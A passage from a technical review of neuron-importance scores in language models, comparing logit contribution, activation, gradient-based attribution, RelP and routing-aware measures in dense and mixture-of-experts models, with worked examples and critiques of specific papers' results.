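In several models, the chosen heads were mostly in late layers, and Gema and colleagues noted that the measure might be biased toward those layers. They checked by patching activations, which also captures indirect effects. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the ten heads with the greatest effects in each model were also mostly in upper layers, so the concentration seems to be real. But only two of those ten in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten by logit contribution. The measure identified a set of heads that mattered together and roughly the right part of the model, but it missed most of the individual heads with the greatest effects.

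Their results also show that a large contribution to the right token isn't enough to make a head important. The heads at the bottom of their ranking also contributed a lot to the answer's logit, but from other parts of the text, and ablating them did no more harm than ablating random heads. One possible reason is that their ablation replaced each head's query with an average, which would leave a constant contribution in place.

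*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared gradient-based scores for neurons in Pythia-1B with and without the responses of later feed-forward layers. Including these responses changed the ranking of neurons, but not the paper's conclusion that the top 16 neurons explain little of the circuit's behaviour early in training and much more later.

### An earlier score based on probability

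Yu and Ananiadou used probabilities instead of logits. They applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream directly after the neuron's own layer, once with the neuron's write and once without it, and took the increase in the log-probability of the correct token:

    score_i = log p(token | h + a_i · w_i) − log p(token | h)

Here h is the stream before the feed-forward layer adds its output. Unlike logit contribution, this measure depends on what is already in the stream and on how the neuron affects competing tokens. It still leaves out the effects of later layers.

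One study tested eight scores of neuron importance on factual questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For each question, it set the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons to zero and measured the probability of the correct answer.

| Ten neurons chosen by | Probability in Llama-7B | Probability in GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|
| (none removed) | 21.5% | 7.1% |
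| Increase in log-probability | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's write alone | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Size of activation | 22.9% | 8.6% |
| Output contribution | 22.6% | 8.1% |

Log-probability from the write alone did nearly as well as Yu and Ananiadou's own score, and they point out that it is close to logit contribution. Removing the neurons with the largest activations or writes made the correct answer slightly more likely. The test favours scores that use the answer token, and activation and output contribution don't use it. Later work still uses these scores for comparison, including *NEAT* (2025), which looks for neurons that represent a given concept.

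In Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou's score mostly selected neurons in layers 17 to 31. They called these "value neurons" and looked separately for "query neurons", earlier neurons that activate them. They identified query neurons by taking the dot product of an earlier neuron's output vector with the value neuron's reading weights. Setting 1,000 query neurons in the shallower layers to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 95%, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. In the worked example, D is a query neuron and the later neuron that reads it is a value neuron. The search is more complicated for gated neurons than the paper's equations imply, because a gated value neuron has two sets of reading weights and an earlier neuron can act on either.

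### How many neurons a task uses

Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, compared logit-based and activation-based scores directly in mixture-of-experts models. To measure what share of a model's neurons a task needs, they used the Model Utilization Index, which comes from earlier work on dense models by Cao and colleagues. *EffiEval* (2025) uses the index to choose small sets of test questions and treats it as a measure of a model's effort on a task.

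The calculation begins with one response to one question. At each token that the model generates, every neuron gets a score for its contribution to that token. A neuron counts as used if its score is among the top 0.1% in its layer at any point in the response. Ying and colleagues then combined the used neurons from every response in a benchmark, counting each neuron once, and divided by the number of neurons in all the experts:

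    utilization = distinct neurons used in any response / all neurons

Utilization measures how much the set of top-ranked neurons varies across tokens and responses, so "the share of neurons a task needs" describes it only loosely. The cutoff selects the top 0.1% at each token, however many neurons the model depends on. If the same neurons ranked highest at every token of every response, utilization would be 0.1%, and it rises as the selection varies more. A benchmark like MMLU gives much higher figures than a set of school mathematics problems because its questions come from many subjects.

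Ying and colleagues calculated the index for 13 open models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and gpt-oss families on seven benchmarks, and tracked another model, OLMoE, through ten stages of training. Newer models often had higher accuracy and lower utilization. From Qwen3-30B-A3B to Qwen3-Next, for example, accuracy on GSM8K (the school mathematics problems) rose from 90.0% to 93.6%, while utilization fell from 7.2% to 5.6%. They think this reflects better generalisation. However, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had higher utilization than DeepSeek-V2 on four of the seven benchmarks, including both coding benchmarks, where they attribute the increase to its extra training on code. In OLMoE, utilization on GSM8K rose and then fell during training, but accuracy never passed 6.4%, so it is hard to conclude much from this change.

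#### Three scores for the same neurons

The index can use any neuron score, and Ying and colleagues tried three. With r for the routing weight, they are:

    default projection:  r · gate · (w · d)
    raw activation:      r · gate · up
    full product:        r · gate · up · (w · d)

The full product is the logit contribution of a neuron in a mixture-of-experts layer, without the final normalisation. The default, used for all the main results, leaves out the up value. This omission seems to be more than a misprint, because restoring the up value changed the results. For example, utilization for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on ARC's science questions rose from 10.5% to 16.0%. As printed, all three formulas also leave out SiLU.

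Leaving out the up value can change the ranking completely. With SiLU put back and a routing weight of 1, the scores in the four-neuron layer are:

| Neuron | Default projection | Raw activation | Full product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.93 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.18 | 3.52 | 0.35 |
| C | 2.19 | 0.73 | 2.19 |
| D | 0 | 1.34 | 0 |

The default score ranks A first, although removing A causes a drop of only 0.39. It also has the wrong sign whenever the up value is negative. Since the cutoff keeps only the highest scores, a neuron that strongly suppresses the chosen token could be counted among those the task uses. The default score also depends on how a neuron's weights are scaled. The earlier rescaling of A by a factor of 10 would reduce its score from 3.93 to 0.39.

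#### Comparing the totals

Ying and colleagues recalculated utilization with both alternatives for six models on four benchmarks, giving 24 figures per score. The raw activation figures correlated with the default's at 0.85 (Pearson) and 0.74 (Spearman, which uses only the order of the figures). The full product figures correlated with the default's at 0.93 and 0.92, respectively. Ying and colleagues concluded that the overall trends were "highly consistent across different methods".

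These correlations compare totals, though, and two scores can give the same total while selecting entirely different neurons. If one score selected neurons 1 to 50 out of 1,000 and another selected neurons 51 to 100, both would give a utilization of 5%. The totals are also bound to agree somewhat, because some benchmarks use a wider variety of neurons than others under any score. ARC had the highest utilization of the four benchmarks in every model, regardless of the score used.

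The difference between the two alternatives also depends on a single model. Without gpt-oss-20b, the Pearson correlation for raw activation rises from 0.85 to 0.99, and the one for the full product falls from 0.93 to 0.90. So the totals are no reason to think that the full product agrees better with the default in general. The utilization figures for GSM8K show how unusual gpt-oss-20b is:

| Model | Default projection | Raw activation | Full product |
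|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.6% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4.8% | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 4.2% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.2% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 6.3% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5.9% | 4.3% | 5.0% |

By either projection, gpt-oss-20b uses the smallest share of its neurons. By raw activation, it uses a larger share than either of the smaller DeepSeek models on all four benchmarks. This contradicts the paper's claim that gpt-oss has the lowest utilization among models of similar size under all three scores. Ying and colleagues suggest that unusually low utilization may explain why OpenAI's models generalise well, but their argument depends on measuring utilization by projection. They would also need to explain why an older model, DeepSeek-MoE, solves only 59.6% of GSM8K problems, compared with 87.9% for gpt-oss-20b, when both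 use 1.6% of their neurons.

Agreement was higher when Ying and colleagues counted experts instead of neurons. They called an expert "key" if it contained at least one used neuron in 60% or more of the responses. The shares of key experts under the default had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with those under raw activation and 0.95 with those under the full product. This comparison is much coarser, since two scores can select the same expert because of different neurons.

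#### Masking the selected neurons

To check whether the selected neurons matter, Ying and colleagues masked them and ran the benchmarks again. As they masked more of the neurons selected on ARC or GSM8K, accuracy fell steadily, and much faster than when they masked random neurons. The drop was especially sharp when they selected the top 0.1% to 0.2%, which is part of their case for the 0.1% cutoff. Neurons selected on ARC affected both benchmarks, while those selected on GSM8K had little effect on ARC. Ying and colleagues attribute this to ARC requiring a wider range of abilities. The paper attributes the main result to gpt-oss in the text, but to Llama-3-8B, which has no experts, in the figure's caption.

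This is decent evidence that the default projection selects neurons the model depends on, despite the missing up value. But random neurons are a weak baseline, particularly in a mixture-of-experts model. In gpt-oss-20b, only 4 of the 32 experts in a layer run for each token, so about seven-eighths of a random selection would be inactive on any given token. A comparison with random neurons from the experts that ran most often would have been a harder test.

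The last figures in the appendix show the masking repeated with neurons selected by raw activation and by the full product. Ying and colleagues used these runs to choose a cutoff for each score, not to decide which score is best. They kept the default score because it is common and takes little compute, so the masking doesn't establish that the default finds more important neurons than raw activation does. A test of that would mask the same number of neurons under each score in the same model and compare the drops in accuracy.

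## Gradient-based estimates and how they treat the gate

Logit contribution gives neuron D a score of zero because it ignores what later layers do with D's write. Ablation captures that effect, but it takes one run of the model per neuron, and Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons. Gradients give a cheaper estimate. One forward pass and one backward pass, the same computation that trains a network, produce the slope of the metric with respect to every neuron's activation at once. Multiplying the slope by the activation estimates how far the metric would fall if the activation went to zero:

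    G_i = a_i · ∂m/∂a_i

This is activation times gradient, the simplest attribution score. With a pair of matched prompts, researchers usually replace a_i with the change in activation between them, so that the score estimates the effect of counterfactual ablation.

The estimate is exact for A, B and C in the worked example because the logit difference is linear in their activations. For D, the slope at its current activation is 2. Raising the activation by 0.1 raises the second coordinate, x2, by 0.2, and the later neuron, which is already above its threshold, adds all of that increase to the logit difference. D's score is therefore 1.34 × 2, or 2.69, although zeroing D lowers the logit difference by only 1.69. The score is too high because the slope falls to zero once D's activation drops below 0.5, where x2 is below 1 and the later neuron adds nothing. This error ranks D above C, which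 has the largest effect in the layer.

Activation times gradient has one clear advantage over raw activation. Multiplying a neuron's up weights by a constant and dividing its output vector by the same constant leaves the score unchanged, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the activation grows. The gradient alone changes, so it is no better than activation in this respect.

### Averaging the slope

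Integrated gradients fixes D's score by averaging the slope over the whole path from zero to the neuron's activation, instead of measuring it only at the end:

    IG_i = a_i · ∫₀¹ (∂m/∂a_i at activation α·a_i) dα

For D, the slope is 0 along the first 37% of the path and 2 along the rest, so the average slope is 1.26. Multiplying by 1.34 gives 1.69, the true effect of zero ablation. The score is exact whenever only one neuron changes, because integrating a function's slope between two points gives the difference between its values there.

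In practice, a computer samples a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points, seven of them have a slope of 2, and D's score comes out at 1.88. Moving one neuron at a time would also cost more than simply ablating it, which defeats the purpose. It is cheaper to move all the neurons in a layer together, but that changes what the scores mean. Take the earlier case in which two neurons replace D and each raises x2 by 0.8:

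| Method | Score for each neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Integrated gradients, both together | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Removing either neuron lowers the logit difference by 0.6, and so does removing both. The second row therefore gives the correct effect for each neuron, and the third gives shares that add up to the correct joint effect, but no single score per neuron could do both.

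The name also covers several calculations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. The first moves the neuron's own activation from its baseline to its actual value, as above. Conductance moves the model's input instead, multiplies the slope by the neuron's change at each step, and adds up the results. The third also moves the input but multiplies the average slope by the neuron's total change, which approximates conductance only if the neuron changes at a steady rate.

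### Why a product doubles the score

Calculating a neuron's activation times gradient doesn't require differentiating through its own gate, because the gradient is taken with respect to the gated product. It does require differentiating through the gates of later neurons, since an early neuron influences the prediction largely through them. At each later neuron, the backward pass has to divide the credit for the product between its two factors.

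Suppose a later neuron has a gate value of 3 and an up value of 4, so its activation is 12, and the metric rises by 1 for each unit of activation. The metric's slope is 4 with respect to the gate value and 3 with respect to the up value, so the gate branch scores 3 × 4 = 12 and the up branch scores 4 × 3 = 12. Each score is correct on its own, since zeroing either factor removes all 12. But an earlier neuron that supplies both values gets the sum of the two scores, 24, for an effect of 12. If its influence passes through three gated layers in a row, its score can be eight times its actual effect. The score of a neuron that writes straight to the output isn't inflated, so the doubling distorts the ranking as well as the totals.

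RelP, short for relevance patching, corrects this with the half rule, which divides the gradient by two wherever two signals multiply. Each branch then gets 6, and the scores sum to 12. (Jafari and colleagues published the method in 2025, and Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time.)

Arora and colleagues prove that two is the right divisor. They first treat the sigmoid inside SiLU as a constant s, for reasons that concern the gate alone. A neuron's activation is then

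    a = s · (w_gate · x) · (w_up · x)

Doubling x now quadruples a. Because a grows with the square of its inputs, the inputs times their gradients add up to 2a, by Euler's theorem. Halving the gradient brings the sum back to a. Integrated gradients also gives each branch 6 if both factors rise from zero together, so the half rule reaches the same answer in one backward pass.

The rule preserves the total, but a single neuron's score can still differ from its ablation effect. If one earlier neuron supplies the whole gate reading and another supplies the whole up reading, removing either would eliminate all 12, but each gets a score of 6. Cases like this may be fairly common, since Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose gate and up vectors are close to orthogonal.

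Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024) instead differentiated only the up branch and treated the gate as fixed when finding the neurons relevant to a particular question. This works for scoring the gated neuron itself because the activation is proportional to the up value, so the up value times its gradient equals the activation times its gradient, or 2.69 for D. But when used to trace influence further back, the method gives all the credit to the neurons that supplied the up value and none to those that opened the gate.

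### Freezing the sigmoid

SiLU causes a separate problem because its slope at a given reading can be quite different from its value divided by that reading. Multiplying the reading by the ordinary slope therefore doesn't recover the gate value. The table shows how much of each neuron's activation the two methods attribute to the gate reading, before any halving.

| Neuron | Gate pre-activation | Activation | Ordinary gradient | Frozen sigmoid |
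|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| B | 2 | 3.52 | 4.36 | 3.52 |
| C | 1 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| D | −1 | 1.34 | 0.36 | 1.34 |

D has the largest error. SiLU is z · σ(z), and its slope at z = −1 is only 0.072. Multiplying that slope by the gate reading of −1 and the up value of −5 gives 0.36, about a quarter of D's activation. At a gate reading of about −1.28, the slope is zero, so the neurons that supplied the reading get no credit. Below that, the slope is negative and the credit has the wrong sign. Kong and colleagues found that these negative gate readings matter for grammar.

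RelP solves this by recording σ(z) during the forward pass and holding it constant during the backward pass. D's sigmoid is 0.269, and 0.269 × −1 × −5 = 1.34, which is its full activation. RelP also freezes the divisor in each normalisation and the attention pattern (the weights that determine how much each position takes from the others). These rules apply only to the backward pass, so the model's predictions don't change.

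Freezing the sigmoid has the same limitation as the half rule. Suppose D's gate reading of −1 is the sum of −2 from one earlier neuron and +1 from another. The frozen rule gives them scores of 2.69 and −1.34, which correctly add up to D's activation of 1.34 after rounding. But if the up value stays at −5, removing the first neuron would lower D's activation by 5.00, and removing the second would lower it by 0.15. The second neuron's score has the wrong sign because the rule ignores how removing the neuron changes the sigmoid. The ordinary gradient also gets that sign wrong, so this example is not a reason to go back to it.

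### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested these scores on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The verb should be "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The metric was the logit difference between the two verb forms.

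For each of four sentence types, they scored every neuron at every token position on 300 pairs and kept the highest scorers as the "circuit". They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs by replacing every other neuron's activation with its mean. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

    faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

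If the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. The reverse test ablates only the circuit. The same ratio, called completeness in this test, should then be close to zero.

Arora and colleagues first found that circuits were about 100 times smaller when they counted the activations entering the down projection as neurons, rather than the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output. Earlier comparisons had used the output coordinates and concluded that neurons need much larger circuits than learned features do. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinearity, which acts on each activation separately and so favors aligning meaningful quantities with individual neurons during training. Each output coordinate mixes the outputs of all 14,336 neurons in the layer.

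That result used integrated gradients with ten steps, and circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's internal vectors as a few active units. With RelP, the neuron circuits no longer had to be larger. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten. RelP also did better when only the original sentences were available and the baseline had to be zero instead of a matched prompt.

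RelP changes the sigmoid, the products, the normalisation and the attention all at once, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from its treatment of the gate. Its advantage may also be specific to small units such as neurons. On a benchmark for finding circuits of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, RelP and a plain-gradient method without these changes both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of integrated gradients and 0.74 for random selection.

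The circuits also included neurons that logit contribution would miss. One neuron in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. On sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", it had a high score at "secretaries", three words before the model predicts the verb. It can't add anything directly to the verb's logit from there, because attention first has to move the information to the last position. The backward pass also goes through attention, so the neuron's score includes this indirect effect.

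Arora and colleagues then traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept the neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five answers, which left 257 neurons for that question. From these they picked 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

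The highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron is in layer 23. Across 50 such questions, Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2. In most cases, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is strong evidence that the score can find individually important neurons. However, they compared RelP with integrated gradients, not activation, so their circuits don't show that activation would have missed the same neurons.

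### When activation is the rival

Activation appeared in an earlier, influential comparison in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., Anthropic, 2025). The paper traces a model's computation with cross-layer transcoders, which replace the feed-forward layers with learned features that can write to several later layers. Arora and colleagues point out that its neuron baseline kept neurons whose activation passed a threshold, and that the paper doesn't report what happens when its gradient-based tracing is run on neurons instead of features. The baseline therefore differs from the paper's method in both the unit and the selection rule, so if it does worse, the cause may be the neurons or the threshold. The comparison doesn't test activation against gradients on the same unit, because it used activation only to select neurons.

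The LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall* reports that many neurons whose activations changed a lot between two prompts had tiny gradients and didn't carry the effect under study. Many others had large gradients but barely changed, and they didn't carry it either. Multiplying each neuron's activation change by its gradient identified the neurons that did carry the effect.

Shilov and colleagues ran the largest direct test. They found their six "an" neurons while searching for "communities", groups of neurons that matter together on many prompts. They scored each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the top prediction's log-probability. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer on each of ten million prompts, linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, and split the resulting network into communities of at most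 128 neurons.

Then they ran ablations on new prompts. A community counted as explaining a prompt if, in at least one layer, removing the community's neurons changed the prediction a lot and removing nearly all the layer's other neurons changed it little. A few neurons that ranked highly on more than a fifth of prompts stayed on in every ablation. Communities explained 10.3% of prompts by this standard, and even in those cases a community may account for only one layer's part in the prediction.

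They chose the score by repeating the search on one million prompts with seven alternatives. The last row of the table comes from shuffling neurons between the communities found using the main score.

| Neurons ranked by | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation times the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation times gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
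| Activation times gradient of the margin over the runner-up | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Output contribution | 2.74% |
| Activation | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
| (shuffled communities) | 2.91% |

Activation alone explained barely a quarter as many prompts as activation times gradient. It did slightly worse than the shuffled communities, which are a harder baseline than they sound because they still consist of neurons that the gradient score selected. Including the length of the output vector added only 0.02 points. The gradient was more useful than the activation, but dropping the activation still reduced the number of explained prompts by more than a third.

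This seems to conflict with the finding by Tigges and colleagues that a model does nearly as well with only its strongest activations. The studies differ mostly in how many neurons they kept. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the selected experts, which is enough to include important neurons with middling activations. Shilov and colleagues kept five out of 14,336, or 0.03%, and the five strongest activations in a layer may well come from neurons that fire strongly on almost every input.

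Shilov and colleagues also checked their score against 28 neurons in layer 18 that a separate study had linked to addition by a different method. On plain sums, the top 40 neurons in that layer by activation times gradient included 17 of the 28. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 reference neurons for that task. Forty neurons chosen at random would include an average of 0.1 reference neurons.

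The score can also find neurons that single ablations miss. With the rest of the feed-forward neurons in their layers removed, the six "an" neurons kept the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions at 0.06, and removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Keeping only one of the six, a neuron in layer 14, gave a divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were removed. Removing that neuron and one other raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. The layer 14 neuron is therefore the strongest of the six, but removing it has little effect as long as the others remain. A community that copies names from earlier in the text lacks this redundancy, and removing a single neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

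### Switching many neurons off together

Activation times gradient is much worse at choosing neurons to delete than at finding a few that matter. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, switched off a fixed share of the feed-forward neurons and attention heads in four models, making a new selection for each generated token. They then compared the models' TruthfulQA answers with reference answers using BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording. The intact Llama-3-8B scored 26.52.

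| Share kept | Size of output | Output times gradient | Its absolute value | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.76 | 1.71 | 3.22 | 7.97 |
| 40% | 11.97 | 3.59 | 6.89 | 21.66 |
| 60% | 15.80 | 5.00 | 12.86 | 26.08 |
| 80% | 16.97 | 7.78 | 16.48 | 27.80 |
| 90% | 14.95 | 20.73 | 18.35 | 29.30 |

Here activation beat the uncorrected gradient score at every level from 20% to 80%, even though Song and colleagues measured it by the gate value, which earlier evidence suggests is the worst of the activation scores. They take a neuron's output to be the output of its activation function, which in Llama is the gate value. This choice does not affect the gradient score, because the gate value times its own gradient equals the full activation times its gradient.

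The result is poor partly because neurons are ranked by the signed score. Deleting from the bottom of this ranking removes the neurons that most strongly oppose the predicted token, and these can be important. With the two extra neurons from the worked example, E and F, this rule would delete F first and leave nothing to cancel E's write of 5. Ranking by the absolute value avoids this, and it improved the result from 5.00 to 12.86 when 60% of neurons were kept.

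Song and colleagues concentrate on another reason. Each slope comes from a run with every neuron on. Once an earlier layer has lost some of its neurons, the activations and slopes in later layers change, and a neuron that looked unimportant may no longer be. They derive an upper limit on the resulting error and add half of it to each neuron's score. With x_i for the neuron's output and g_i for its gradient, the corrected score is

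    C_i = x_i · g_i + ½ · |x_i| · √(Σ_k g_k²)

where k runs over all the neurons in the layer. This did best at every level in the Llama test. With 40% kept, it lost less than 5 points.

The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the correction is the size of the neuron's output times a large constant. If all 14,336 gradients in a Llama layer were the same size, the correction would be 60 times larger than the original score, and the ranking would be almost identical to ranking by output size alone. The two methods should then give similar results, but the corrected score reached 21.66 and size alone reached 11.97. Either a few neurons have far larger gradients than the rest, so that the original score still matters for them, or something else differs between the two runs.

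The derivation is also doubtful for gated models. It relies on a lemma that the activation-times-gradient scores in one layer add up to the same total as those in a later layer, which is true if everything in between is linear. Arora and colleagues show that across a gated layer with the sigmoid frozen, the earlier total is twice the later one. Several corrected BLEU scores are also higher than the intact model's, which suggests that BLEU on this test isn't a clean measure of how much of the model's ability remains. Song and colleagues attribute those gains to the removal of neurons with negative scores.

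The results for the uncorrected scores are still informative and consistent with those of Shilov and colleagues. Activation times gradient works well for finding a handful of neurons that a prediction depends on. It is much less reliable for choosing which half of the model to remove, because small errors in thousands of low scores add up and the gradients no longer apply once so many neurons are gone.

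### Looking at what comes next

Researchers also describe what a unit does by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) tests how well such descriptions predict which unit will change the model's behaviour. The units were features of a cross-layer transcoder rather than neurons.

In one example, two features respond most strongly to texts about green and directly promote words for green. Both are active on the same token of a question about the colour of grass, but inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect. They differ in the features they feed into. The effective one connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the other connects to features for writing colour codes. When the question is about the code for green, inhibiting this second feature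 changes the answer to the code for blue.

The note ranks these connections by the weights between features, adjusted for how often the features are active together. To test the idea more widely, Anthropic's researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features in which only one affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked a language model, Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group using different descriptions. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the feature that affected the answer first, and guessing would give 0.5.

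| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The comparison here used descriptions based on activation, not activation values, and these descriptions did barely better than guessing. Adding the direct effect on tokens, which is the same idea as logit contribution, made almost no difference. Adding downstream connections helped more, but 0.355 is still far from 0, and ten groups is a small sample. The researchers also made the groups hard on purpose by choosing features that the usual descriptions couldn't separate. Descriptions based on activation presumably do better on features picked at random.

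In November, Shone and Dunlap made a similar case for neurons by looking at what each one contributes as well as what makes it fire. Their "John" neuron promotes the name John, but an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. These findings support reading a neuron's output, but they don't show which neurons to read first because none of them comes from comparing activation with another importance score.

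The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selects neurons using both the passages that activate them most and what they write, then uses them to detect harmful text and steer models. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

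## How routing weights change the measure

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a neuron's usual output, a_i · w_i, is multiplied by its expert's routing weight, r_e, so its output contribution is r_e · |a_i| · ‖w_i‖. All the neurons in an expert share the same routing weight on a given token, so it can't change their order within that expert. It does matter when comparing neurons in different experts, or one neuron on different tokens.

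Suppose the four-neuron layer is expert 1, with a routing weight of 0.2, and expert 2 also runs, with a routing weight of 0.8. Expert 2 has one active neuron, P, with an activation of 1 and an output vector of (1, 0).

| Neuron | Routing weight | Size of write, unweighted | Size of write, weighted | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
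| C | 0.2 | 2.19 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| D | 0.2 | 2.69 | 0.54 | 0 |
| P | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Without the routing weight, C's write is 2.19 and P's is 1. With it, C's falls to 0.44 and P's to 0.80, so P's is now larger, and zeroing each neuron gives the same two numbers. A routing weight can also remove a neuron's total effect, not just shrink it. D's weighted write is still the second largest, but its total effect drops from 1.69 to zero, because the second coordinate now reaches only 0.54 and the later neuron responds only above 1.

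Activation times gradient needs no correction, since the slope already includes the routing weight. For C, the slope is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, and multiplying it by the activation of 0.73 gives 0.44. Activation and output contribution do need to be multiplied by the routing weight. The scores behind the utilization index of Ying and colleagues also include this weight, and set it to 1 for shared experts that always run. A weight of 1 isn't right for every model. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Chen and Yao, 2026) describes a learned gate on the shared expert of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which averages between 0.15 and 0.18 depending on the type of layer.

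### Averaging over tokens

The order can change again over a whole dataset, because an expert writes nothing on tokens that the router sends elsewhere. Suppose expert 1 runs on 90 tokens of a 100-token text and expert 2 runs on 10, and that C and P write the same amount whenever their experts run.

| Score | C | P |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the tokens routed to the expert | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Average over all 100 tokens | 0.39 | 0.08 |

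Both averages are valid. The average over all tokens is the right one for judging how much worse the model would do on the text as a whole without P. But if P handles, say, chemical formulas, and the text contains few of them, that average makes P look useless when it is only rarely needed.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, use a score that falls between the two. They call it routing-aware magnitude profiling, or RAMP:

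    RAMP_i = ‖w_i‖ · √( Σ_t (r_e,t · a_i,t)² )

The sum runs over all tokens, with a routing weight of zero where the expert doesn't run. Squaring makes a few large writes count for more than many small ones. C still scores higher, 4.16 to 2.53, but P would overtake it if expert 2 ran 30% as often as expert 1, compared with 55% under the plain average.

Zhou and colleagues scored the neurons of six models on nine kinds of text, including code, medicine and Chinese, and kept the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%.

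Some of that difference must come from the router. If two samples use the same experts, their top neurons will overlap even if the neurons within each expert are picked at random. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much overlap this would produce, and the real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher. When they divided each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert received, samples of the same kind still had more top neurons in common. However, the median correlations between the experts that held a domain's distinctive neurons and the experts that the router preferred for that domain fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38. A high RAMP score therefore partly reflects how often a neuron's expert runs.

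### What happens when an expert is removed

Engineers remove whole experts more often than single neurons, because every expert takes up memory even if it rarely runs. Deleting an expert removes its output and also changes the routing. The router selects the expert with the next-highest score instead, then rescales the weights of all the selected experts so that they add up to 1.

In the example, suppose the router scored expert 1 at 0.2, expert 2 at 0.8, and expert 3, which was not selected, at 0.05. If expert 2 is deleted, experts 1 and 3 run instead, with weights of 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 and 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, so expert 1 has four times its old weight. If expert 3 also outputs (1, 0), the layer's output changes from (1.39, 0.54) to (2.55, 2.15), and D's write is large enough to activate the later neuron again. The logit difference rises from 1.39 to 3.70, even though expert 2 had been increasing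 it. Setting expert 2's output to zero without changing the routing would have lowered the logit difference by 0.80.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, write out the change in the layer's output when expert e disappears and expert q replaces it:

    Δ_e = r_e · f_e + Σ_i (r_i − r′_i) · f_i − r′_q · f_q

Here i runs over the experts that stay selected, and r′ is a weight after the removal. The first term is the output the layer loses. The rest is a rerouting term, which contains the reweighting of the surviving experts and the replacement's output. The exact damage is the length of Δ_e, summed over every token that used the expert.

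Calculating this means repeating the routing for every candidate expert, so Liu and colleagues also tried leaving out the rerouting term:

    approximate damage = Σ_t r_e,t · ‖f_e,t‖

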